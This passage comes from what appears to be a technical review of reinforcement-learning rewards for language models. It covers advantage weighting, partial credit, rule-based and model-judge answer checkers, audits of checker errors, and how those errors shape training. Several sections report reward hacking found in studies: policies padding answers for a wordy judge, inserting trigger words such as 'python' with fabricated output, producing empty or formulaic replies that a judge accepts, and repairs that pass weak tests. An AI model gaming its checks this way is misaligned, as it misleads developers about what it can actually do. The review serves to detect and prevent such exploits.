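Other evidence suggests giving failures less weight. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, argue that when successes are rare, the many failures can dominate the update and suppress partly useful reasoning. They subtract the group mean, leave out the division by the standard deviation and multiply negative advantages by a weight between 0 and 1. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had to find the causes of faults in mobile networks:

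| Weight on negative advantages | Final reward | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (learn from successes only) | 0.71 | 16 tokens |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 653 tokens |
| 1 (full weight) | 0.72 | 696 tokens |
| Adjusted to the balance of positive and negative advantages | 0.84 | 686 tokens |

Ordinary GRPO reached 0.73. When the policy learned only from successes, it collapsed to guessing in a few words, so the failures evidently carried information. This method does not help with uniform groups, because their advantages are still zero. These results and Nie and colleagues' result suggest that the best weight for failures depends on the task and on how often the policy succeeds.

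### Partial credit

Partial credit addresses sparse rewards by letting responses earn different scores even when none is fully correct. When Ahmadi et al. rescored responses with credit for each criterion, 62.2% of them earned some credit. He et al. replaced exact matching with an F1 score, which measures word overlap between the response and the reference answer, and the average task reward was 0.23 by the fifth step.

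Such a signal does not guarantee much learning. The best model from He and colleagues raised F1 from 0.119 to 0.131 on one benchmark and from 0.141 to 0.155 on another. Word overlap is also a poor measure of correctness. One of their questions has the reference answer "24 days", and the wrong answer "33 days" would score 0.5 because half the words match. Another has the reference answer "Spotify", and their model's correct 14-word reply would score only 0.13.

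The medical model improved more, from 36.2% to 50.2% on held-out heart questions. Its reward grew faster than the share of points earned and included a bonus for questions with many criteria. A plain weighted sum of the criteria also gives partial credit, but training on it reached only 39.6%. The same judge model scored responses in training and in the final test, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that judge scores highly. A clinician reviewed 56 of the trained model's responses and found 34 clinically acceptable, but did not review the untrained model's responses.

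### The case for a binary reward

Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, compared a binary reward with a *dense* one, which adds partial credit for features of a response. Both versions started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The binary reward was 1 for a correct final answer. The dense reward added 0.10 for putting an answer in a box, 0.15 for using recognizable units and 0.20 for writing a fraction that algebra software could read. It subtracted 0.25 for violating a conservation law and capped the total at 1.

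Because of the cap, a correct response scores 1 with or without the extras, unless it loses points for a conservation error. The extras mostly affect the ranking of wrong responses. The table shows the rewards from Yang's example, a problem whose answer is 19.6 newtons, and the advantages calculated from them.

| Final answer | Features of the working | Binary advantage | Dense reward | Dense advantage |
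|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 (four responses) | various | +1 | 1 | +0.96 |
| 42.0 | units and a fraction | −1 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 42.0 | a fraction | −1 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| 19.8 | units | −1 | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| none | rambling | −1 | 0 | −1.59 |

The dense reward penalizes 19.8, a near miss, twice as heavily as a well-presented 42.0. If the four wrong responses had formed their own group, the binary reward would have provided no signal, but the dense reward would have given the well-presented 42.0 an advantage of +1.23. Dividing by a small standard deviation turns minor differences in presentation into a full-sized update toward a wrong answer. Yang found that the extras changed the order of 14.3% of pairs within groups, and that both responses were wrong in 87% of those pairs.

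After 60 training steps, the binary version led by 8.9, 6.4 and 4.9 points on three benchmarks with open-ended questions. The dense version led by 0.7 points on a fourth and by at most 0.6 on multiple-choice questions. The comparison used one run of each version. Across three binary runs, scores varied by only one or two points on the benchmarks with gaps of 6.4 and 4.9, so those gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Scores varied much more on the benchmark with the 8.9-point gap, although the binary run used in the comparison was the weakest of the three. Yang did not remove the extras one at a time, so it is unclear which of them lowered the scores.

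Yang's setup also favored the binary reward. It used groups of 16, dynamic sampling and problems that the policy sometimes solved, so many groups were mixed and there was little need for partial credit. In the medical study, almost no group would have been mixed with a binary reward, and each criterion was itself part of a good answer. Partial credit is most useful when, as in that study, full success is very rare and the points measure real progress on the task. A policy may exploit partial credit if it can earn points without getting closer to a correct answer. The same applies to graded credit for nearly correct boxes or clicks in images.

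Tan and colleagues observed such exploitation when they replaced the accuracy reward with a judge model's score for reasoning quality. Accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0% in the first 300 steps. Responses then kept getting longer because the judge scored wordy ones higher. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the reward approached its maximum. The policy had begun to produce memorized filler unrelated to the question.

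Multiplying the judge's score by the accuracy reward prevented the collapse because wrong responses then received no reward, but the best accuracy was 46.7%, barely above the 46.3% from the accuracy reward alone. In groups with both right and wrong responses, the large difference between right and wrong outweighed the differences in quality. To fix this, the team calculated two advantages and added them. One compares right with wrong across the whole group, and the other compares the judge's scores among the correct responses only. A wrong response therefore cannot gain from the judge's score, and a group of all correct responses still gives a signal if their scores differ. This method reached 51.3%, but it required a 20-billion-parameter judge to read every correct response.

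## Writing the answer checker and measuring its mistakes

Every advantage in the preceding sections depends on the answer checker's result. A rule-based checker usually extracts the final answer from the response, normalizes it (rewrites it in a standard form) and compares it with the reference answer. An error at any of these steps can cause the checker to reject a correct response, and a rule that fixes one kind of error often causes another.

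### From response to verdict

Extraction fails when the answer is not where the checker looks. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, took the last boxed expression, or the words after "answer is" if there was no box, or the last non-empty line if there was neither. If a response with no box and no such phrase gave 12 and then ended on a new line with "This agrees with the estimate above," the checker would compare that sentence with the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

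Normalization removes formatting differences that don't change the answer. Models usually write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language with several commands for the same fraction, so the checker should treat `\frac{1}{2}` and `\dfrac{1}{2}` alike. It should also ignore a trailing period. Units are harder to handle, because deleting them makes "18.8" match the reference answer "18.8°" but also makes "3 minutes" match "3 hours". Deleting commas turns "1,000" into 1000, but it also turns the list "1,3" into 13.

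The simplest method compares answers character by character, but it rejects unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3, and decimal equivalents. Converting both answers to numbers fixes these cases but cannot handle an answer such as x + 1. For that, algebra software can subtract one expression from the other and test whether the difference simplifies to zero, though this is sometimes so slow that the checker needs a time limit. Some checkers try all three methods in turn and accept the answer if any of them finds a match. This accepts more correct answers, but it can also accept more wrong ones because an answer has to pass only one of the three.

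A checker cannot compare some answers without knowing the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the example of a problem about an acute angle, where the reference answer is π/4 and the response is 45°. The two angles are equal, but a checker that drops the degree sign compares 0.785 with 45. Whether order matters also depends on the question, since {2, 1} and {1, 2} are the same set but (2, 1) and (1, 2) are different points.

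### An audit with rewritten answers

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured such failures without labeling any responses. It applied 43 rewriting rules to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic. Some rules, such as adding a period, preserve the meaning by construction, so any rejection is a false negative. Others, such as shifting a number by one, change the meaning, so any acceptance is a false positive. Xin reported results for a third kind, such as adding a unit, separately because developers can reasonably disagree about whether to accept the rewritten answer.

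Four checkers gave 307,420 verdicts in total. Two used Hugging Face's math-verify library, one with the default setting, which reads LaTeX, and one with a setting that reads only plain expressions. The third was a text normalizer derived from DeepSeekMath's code, and the fourth tried an exact text match, then a numerical comparison, then an algebraic one. The table shows how often each checker accepted rewrites that preserve the meaning. The middle column is calculated from the paper's counts.

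| Checker | Accepted, among forms it claims to handle | Accepted, among all 31,266 rewrites | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% | whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |
| math-verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% | whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Text normalizer | 95.2% | about 87% | whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |

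The text normalizer leads because of how it was scored. Rewritten sets and unreduced fractions are outside its stated scope, so Xin left them out of its score, though it rejected every one. A developer whose problems have such answers would see no advantage over the cascade. The two math-verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites, so readers learn little about how a team computed its rewards if it names the library but not the setting.

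The only correct rewrites that the cascade failed on were those it could not parse. If the training script turns a parsing crash into a reward of 0, the policy receives the same penalty as for a wrong answer, but the developer has to fix the parsing rather than the comparison of answers.

Both math-verify settings rejected a correct fraction when a period or a line break followed it. Such failures made up a large share partly because half of the audit's rewrites (15,704) changed only whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of these and a similar share (37.5%) of the rewritten sets. Real responses may also contain fewer stray characters than the audit's rewrites. In the follow-up study, Xin ran four simpler rule-based checkers on 24,998 groups of eight responses from a small model. Switching from one checker to another changed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of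 groups.

The audit also found a false positive that depends on the size of the answer. The cascade accepts a number a for a reference answer r if

|a − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|

For a reference answer of 500, the permitted error is 0.05, so 501 fails. For 10,000, it is exactly 1, so 10,001 passes. For 250,000, any whole number within 25 passes. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers to problems with reference answers below 10,000 and accepted all 206 to problems with reference answers of 10,000 or more. The false-positive rate of 16% is an average over both groups, so it doesn't show this threshold. Counting problems often have large whole-number answers and are prone to off-by-one mistakes, so the checker should require exact equality for them and keep the tolerance for rounded decimals.

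### Error rates on real responses

Rewrites show what mistakes a checker can make, but measuring how often it makes them requires responses labeled as correct or incorrect. Two common measures are *precision*, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and *recall*, the share of correct responses that the checker accepts. Huang and colleagues sampled responses to problems from four mathematics training sets and one set covering science and other subjects. GPT-4o labeled the responses, and its labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels on a sample of 1,000. The table gives the recall of three widely used checkers on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

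| Problem set | Verl (mostly text matching) | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepScaleR | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| ORZ-Math | 89% | 94% | 95% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 35% | 58% | 47% |

Precision was at least 98% in every case. Recall was lower for responses from stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers. A checker that works well at the start of training may therefore reject more correct answers later.

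A checker with high precision on a strong model's responses can have much lower precision in training. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones. If 800 of 1,000 responses are correct, it accepts 720 correct and 10 wrong ones, for a precision of 98.6%. If only 50 are correct, it accepts 45 correct and about 48 wrong ones, and precision falls to about 49%. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts, is 5% in both cases and is the better number to report.

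*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined only rejected responses. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times, and a rule-based checker rejected 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct. The team reviewed 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake. Those 87,000 are about 9% of the roughly one million responses, which implies that the checker's recall is around 90% at most, in line with Huang and colleagues' results for mathematics.

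The team sorted the false negatives into seven classes:

| Class | Reference answer | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Language and context | any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Numerical form | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Sets and lists | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
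| Choice of symbols | α, β | a, b |

Language differences were the most common class of false negatives, followed by formatting and notation. Some of the examples are debatable. If a question asks for an exact value and the solution is 600/7, then 85.71 is arguably wrong. The true share of false negatives therefore depends on what the developer wants the model to learn.

The best comparison method also depends on the type of answer. People labeled 5,556 of the responses in Xin's follow-up study. For small numbers, exact text comparison was right 76% of the time and numerical comparison 99%. Numerical comparison could not handle intervals, while text comparison after normalization was right on 96% of them. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the checkers disagreed, so these figures help in choosing a method but are not estimates of the error rate in training.

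### Language models as judges

A language model can recognize that 45° answers a question about an angle, but it tends to accept wrong responses, whereas a rule tends to reject correct ones. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker on 500 MATH problems accepted no wrong responses but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A language model accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and still rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Other judges are stricter, such as a 7-billion-parameter reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

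Judges can also accept responses that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols, such as a colon, and stock opening phrases as correct 80.6% of the time on average, while GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. Both models date from 2024, and newer judges may do better, but larger judges in that study did not reliably make fewer of these errors.

A common compromise is to consult the judge only when the rules reject a response. On Skywork-OR1, adding a small judge trained for this purpose raised the recall of Huang and colleagues' Hugging Face checker from 88% to 98%, while precision fell from 98.8% to 98.0%. These figures come from a fixed set of responses, but a policy in training can learn to exploit a judge that did well on such a set.

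### Wrong references and weak tests

If the reference answer is wrong, even a perfect comparison rejects every correct response and rewards any response that repeats the error. Reference answers can also be incomplete. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) gives the example of asking for three cities in Europe, which has many correct answers that share no city with the stored one. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as bad labels and found that 16.4% were correct, because the references were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. In a sample of problems that ask for a database query, 62% had annotation errors.

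Programs are usually checked with test suites instead of reference answers, and the usual mistake of these suites is to accept wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that adding about 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, lowered models' pass@k by up to 19.3–28.9%. On MBPP, a similar set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that an extended suite rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of these programs were wrong, so the extended suite had also rejected correct programs.

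Larger tasks leave more room for bugs. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model must repair real software, a program that searched for loopholes found incorrect repairs that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. This figure doesn't measure how often a policy would produce such repairs. Having a language model write additional tests was not a reliable fix, because 61.9% of these tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

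### Matching labels for images

Image tasks often have answers of one or two words, which are easy to compare as text. The classification reward in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) requires the model to copy a class name from a list "character-for-character". This suits a short list. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave four models the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and between 0.9% and 26.8% of their answers were not on the list. Replacing each such answer with the class name closest in meaning raised one model's accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%. Used in a reward, this replacement could also create false positives. For example, "seagull" is not on the list, and if it mapped to "albatross", the model would be rewarded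 for naming the wrong bird.

Some of ImageNet's labels are faulty. "Laptop" and "notebook computer" are separate classes, so an exact match can reject a synonym. When the team relabeled 31,250 images, 38% had more than one valid label, and in about 10% the original label was not among the valid ones. Another 4% had no valid label. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4% with the new labels, partly because the team counted any answer as correct for images with no valid label.

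When a model doesn't choose from a fixed list, its answer can be correct but vague. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of answering "dog" for a photograph of a samoyed. An exact-match checker gives "dog" the same reward as "cat". The paper instead uses a judge model that sorts answers into six grades, from wrong to more specific than the reference, so the developer can decide how much detail to require.

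Visual question answering has the same problem with wording. In *ReasonVQA* (2025), the answer "a man" fails against the reference "male", even if the checker searches for the reference inside the response. Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, describe a model that read "Air France" on a plane and was marked wrong because the reference was "Airfrance". They had a language model review about 37,000 answers that the official scoring of six benchmarks had marked wrong. On ST-VQA, which asks about text in photographs, it accepted 28–48% of the openly available models' rejected answers. On a chart benchmark with mostly numerical answers, it accepted at most about 4%. The language model received only text, not the images, so it could not catch mistakes in the references.

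Adding accepted forms of the reference answers worked better than trimming the responses. It raised official accuracy by 1.06 points without making any correct verdict wrong, whereas trimming raised it by 0.26 points and made 31 correct verdicts wrong. Both together recovered only 17% of the acceptable answers that the judge had identified. Looser matching does not always help, however. In *Eye-Q* (2026), a set of visual word puzzles, most answers that failed an exact match were far from the reference in meaning, so the models had not solved the puzzles.

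### Testing a checker before training

These results suggest a test that takes a few days at most and needs no training run:

1. Compare every reference answer with itself, then with harmless rewrites: a trailing period, a line break, a box, an unreduced fraction, a reordered set. Count rejections and crashes separately.
2. Submit answers that are certainly wrong, such as numbers off by one at several sizes, lists with a missing element, an empty response, a lone colon, and a response that lists several candidates. For code, submit programs with known bugs.
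3. Sample real responses from the base model and from a stronger model, whose answers may resemble those the policy will give later. Have people label some that the checker accepted and some that it rejected, and break the errors down by answer type.
4. Look for problems on which a strong model repeatedly gives the same answer and the checker rejects it. Either the reference or the checker is often at fault.
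5. After every change to the rules, repeat all the earlier tests. *AutoVerifier* (2026) adds a rule only if it works on the examples that motivated it, leaves counterexamples alone, covers new cases and breaks no earlier verdict.
6. Record the checker's version and settings, including how it extracts answers.

The labeled sample should contain only one response per problem, because a checker's errors on the same problem tend to be correlated. Xin estimated a correlation of 0.53 between errors within a group of responses to the same problem. At that correlation, eight responses provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Xin calculated the correlation from the checkers' verdicts, without the human labels, and part of it may come from differences in difficulty between problems.

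The two sets of labels also need weighting. Suppose the checker accepts 3,000 of 10,000 responses, and people label 200 accepted and 200 rejected ones. If 2 of the labeled accepted responses are wrong, about 30 of the 3,000 are. If 20 of the labeled rejected responses are correct, about 700 of the 7,000 are. The base model then gave about 2,970 + 700 = 3,670 correct responses, and the checker rejected 19% of them, although only 10% of its rejections were mistakes. Its false-positive rate is about 30/6,330, or 0.5%. Small samples can miss rare errors, so even if all 200 labeled accepted responses were correct, up to about 1.5% of all the responses the checker accepts could still be wrong.

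## What a checker's mistakes do to training

Two checkers with the same error rate can have very different effects on a training run. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and *systematic* if it also depends on the problem or on the response's wording. Random errors slow learning but largely cancel out over many groups. But if a checker makes a systematic error, such as consistently accepting wrong responses that contain a certain phrase, the policy can learn to write that phrase instead of solving the problem.

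### Random errors and the factor J

Let FP be the false-positive rate and FN the false-negative rate. A correct response earns 1 − FN on average, and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

J = (1 − FN) − FP = 1 − FP − FN

Subtracting the group mean lowers the average rewards for correct and wrong responses equally, so the difference between them, J, still measures how strongly the average update favors correct responses. J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that decides by coin toss, and negative for one that is more likely to accept a wrong response than a correct one. For the rule checker compared earlier with a model judge on 500 MATH problems, J is 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896. For the judge, it is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502.

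*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes where training leads when the checker makes random errors. If J is positive, the policy's success rate on a problem rises toward 100%, and the size of J affects only how fast. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as at J = 1. If J is zero, the rewards give training no direction, and if J is negative, wrong responses come to dominate.

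GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which the checker's errors change. For large groups, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses is J/σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q is the share of responses the checker accepts. The table compares this gap with the one a perfect checker would produce.

| Policy's true success rate | Rule checker (J = 0.896) | Model judge (J = 0.502) |
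|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 23% |
| 25% | 93% | 44% |
| 50% | 90% | 51% |
| 95% | 55% | 28% |

False positives do the most damage on hard problems. When the policy's success rate is 5%, the judge accepts 36% of responses, and about one in nine of those is correct. False negatives matter more once the policy has nearly mastered a problem. When its success rate is 95%, about two thirds of the responses that the rule checker rejects are correct.

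These results rest on the strong assumptions that errors are random, that the policy already solves the problem sometimes, and that each problem can be treated separately. Final accuracy is also the same only with unlimited training and no KL penalty. With a penalty, as Gupta and Joshi note, accuracy settles at a level that depends on J. An average J can also hide problems on which the checker misleads the policy. For example, if a problem's reference answer is wrong, FN is 1, so J cannot be above zero.

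Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs while corrupting its rewards at chosen rates. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But because training lasted only two passes through the data, slower learning meant a lower final score. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model reached 20.8% without added errors. At J = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

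### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic checker errors using addition and subtraction of three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. These answers can be checked exactly, so they could track true accuracy alongside the reward the policy received. They trained two openly available models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO and groups of four. In each run, they added one kind of error to an otherwise perfect checker. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems.

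| Error added to the checker | Qwen, pass@1 | OLMo, pass@1 | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | steady rise |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong responses | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct responses | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Rejects correct responses containing a common LaTeX formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
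| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

The systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policy could avoid them. It stopped using the formula marker and then learned the arithmetic. In a more extreme run, the checker rejected every correct answer in English, so almost no response earned a reward at first. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the task. A policy can't avoid the false negatives in this way if the checker rejects all correct answers in an entire subject.

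The near-miss rule caused a plateau because the policy quickly learned to get close enough. By about step 50, the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer, so most groups had identical rewards and gave no signal. By then, J had fallen from a much higher starting value to almost zero. With "Certainly", the policy opened its responses with that word, and its arithmetic stayed mostly sound. With "python", it wrote code for the calculation and then made up the output.

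J cannot explain this collapse. The checker never rejected a correct response, so J was 1 − FP and could not become negative. The theory of random errors would therefore predict no progress at worst, yet Qwen's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6%. At the start, a response containing "python" always earned the reward, while an ordinary one earned it only about a fifth of the time. The policy shifted toward responses containing "python", which earned the reward whether or not the answer was right.

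The checker's initial error rate was also a poor predictor of how well the trained models did. When the team halved the near-miss range, so that the checker accepted wrong answers only above the true value or only below it, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided range leads the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

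### Why the trigger must be within reach

To find out why "Certainly" and "python" led to such different outcomes, the team defined a trigger's *conditional advantage*. This is the average advantage of the responses that contain the trigger, calculated from the true rewards. It is positive if those responses tend to be correct more often than the others in their group. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. All the phrases already appeared in 5–15% of the model's responses. Four of the runs show the pattern:

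| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that accompany good work led to a plateau, since the policy could use them and still calculate correctly. "Let me verify" and "reason step by" were about equally strong signs of poor work, but only the more common one caused a collapse, in which the policy repeated its instructions instead of answering. This is probably because the trigger phrase competes with correct solutions. A common phrase can spread before the policy learns the task. If the phrase is rare, correct solutions may spread first, and using it then adds little reward.

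Other runs confirm that a false positive harms training only if the policy can readily produce the responses that trigger it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" in training, so its checker made no errors and the model learned normally. When the checker accepted any response within a certain length range, the policy had trouble hitting the range, and most runs were only delayed. When the checker accepted "python" only half the time, training no longer collapsed and the policy did not exploit the error. At 80%, Qwen began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps. The harm a flaw does therefore depends on the policy, so a developer should test a checker on responses from the model that will train against it.

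The main pattern held in three repeated runs, with two other training algorithms, and in a 32-billion-parameter model. But the team used only one arithmetic task and inserted all the errors by hand. Real checkers can have several flaws at once, and the policy has to discover them.

A policy can learn to exploit a checker's mistakes. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of responses, and then trained a policy on rewards from a rule checker backed up by this judge. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy's answers fell. The policy had learned to produce empty or formulaic responses that the judge accepted, a weakness of model judges noted earlier.

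Models do not learn to exploit some other false positives. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) used programming problems whose tests missed some bugs. These tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps.

### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

Some researchers have found that models tolerate many wrong rewards, while others report heavy losses. Gupta and Joshi summarize experiments by Lv and colleagues (2025), Plesner and colleagues (2026), El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), and Zhu and Kang (2026). In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compare results across model families and subjects.

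| Study | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | All rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without errors |
| Lv and colleagues | All rewards reversed on 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B | collapse |
| Plesner and colleagues | Rewards reversed in up to 15% of groups | best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run |
| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of individual rewards reversed | loss of 3.0–4.7 points |
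| El Mansouri and colleagues | Individual rewards reversed at random | loss of 0.2–30.7 points, depending on the model |
| Zhu and Kang | 10–100% of reference answers replaced by the model's own wrong answers | average loss of 1.5–9.8 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference answers replaced by the model's most common wrong answer | Qwen keeps its gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong; Llama deteriorates from 50% |

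The disagreement comes partly from whether the errors affect whole groups or individual responses. Reversing all eight rewards in a group of wrong responses leaves them all equal, so the group still gives no signal. Reversing only one gives that wrong response an advantage of +2.65. Errors in individual responses also affect more groups, since at an error rate of 10%, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one.

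The effect of a wrong reference answer depends on whether the policy ever gives the same answer. If the reference is unrelated to the problem, the policy never matches it and the problem provides no training signal. Egashira and colleagues report that training failed completely when Zhu and Kang randomized the references. But if the reference is a mistake that the policy makes 30% of the time, 94% of groups of eight responses contain both rewarded and unrewarded answers, and each update from those groups reinforces the mistake.

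Models from different families can respond differently to training even when J is the same. Reversing 30% of rewards gives a J of 0.4, which should only slow learning, but it made Lv and colleagues' Llama model collapse. Rahman and colleagues attribute such differences to what the model learned before reinforcement learning. Qwen tolerated 70% wrong labels in mathematics, but its performance deteriorated once 50% of labels were wrong on graph problems, which are rare in pretraining data. Llama's training reward in mathematics was nearly the same regardless of how many labels were wrong, which suggests that the model was memorizing whatever answers earned a reward.

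To test this explanation, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and then had it imitate 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning. Reinforcement learning then improved the model even when 70% of the labels were wrong. A model that imitated the solutions without the extra pretraining did not improve meaningfully with those labels.

The training setup also affects how much performance drops. El Mansouri and colleagues used a fixed number of passes, a KL penalty and no clipping. When they restored clipping in a short test, the model trained on noisy rewards gained about 6 points, so the checker's errors alone can't explain their largest drops. Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data Is Destructive* conflicts less with Rahman and colleagues' work than its title implies, since 10% wrong labels lowered scores by only 1.5 points. The remaining disagreement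 is partly about how large a drop still counts as tolerating errors.

### When an error is harmless or useful

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that accuracy is the wrong measure of a checker because some errors have no effect and others help. In a simplified model of training, the push an output receives equals its probability times its advantage. A wrong reward for a very improbable output therefore barely changes the policy, even if the update takes every possible output into account. This supports the finding that a false positive affects training only if the policy is likely enough to produce it. But the proof covers a fixed training time, and for longer runs the output must be more improbable for the result to hold.

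A checker's error can help training when outputs can meet the developer's real goal to different degrees. Suppose the best output deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1, and the policy produces the best output 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30%. The average reward is then −0.44. The push toward each output is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144 for the best output and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the mediocre one, about 26 times as large. The policy can settle on the mediocre output and take a very long time to leave it. If the checker wrongly gives the mediocre output the lowest reward, the policy moves toward the best one sooner.

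The team proved this for a single prompt and a simple policy with exact updates. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as beginning with a verb and meeting some other requirement. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at first, the policy could learn only that one under partial credit, but it learned both under the all-or-nothing reward. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. In some exceptions, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so initial difficulty alone does not determine which reward to use.

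This argument doesn't show that false negatives are useful in ordinary mathematics training. If every correct answer is equally good, rejecting one removes a signal the policy needs. A strict checker helps only if the responses it rejects fall short of what the developer wants and the policy already produces better ones some of the time.

### What the remedies gain and cost

To recover false negatives, Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks only the responses that the rules reject. False negatives had made some usable groups of responses appear entirely wrong. Early in training, the rule checker found no correct response for 50% of problems, while larger language models found none for 35%. TinyV added about 6% to the training cost and raised the average score on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5% for one 7-billion-parameter model and from 57.2% to 60.0%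 for another that specialized in mathematics.

Much of this gain came from a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from problems with hard-to-check answers. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The training problems, too, were ones the rule checker was known to fail on. A developer whose problems mostly have plain numbers as answers should expect a smaller gain.

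Huang and colleagues' hybrid checker used a general 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for the second check. Training with it instead of the rules alone raised the average on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and took 25.7% longer. More training with the rules alone did not close the gap. On general science questions, where the rules missed more than half of the correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points. When the team replaced the general model with their fine-tuned judge, the best average was 55.6%, and accuracy later collapsed.

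Whether a judge writes out its reasoning may matter more than its accuracy on a fixed test. Huang and colleagues also trained with a 3-billion-parameter checker that gives a verdict without writing out reasoning. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, though a stronger policy might still find a weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that fine-tuning another judge on responses it had wrongly accepted prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge. A new search still found responses that the improved judges wrongly accepted 8.75–31% of the time.

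A *gradient correction* leaves the checker alone and adjusts the update for known error rates. One method replaces the reward r with

(r − FP) / J

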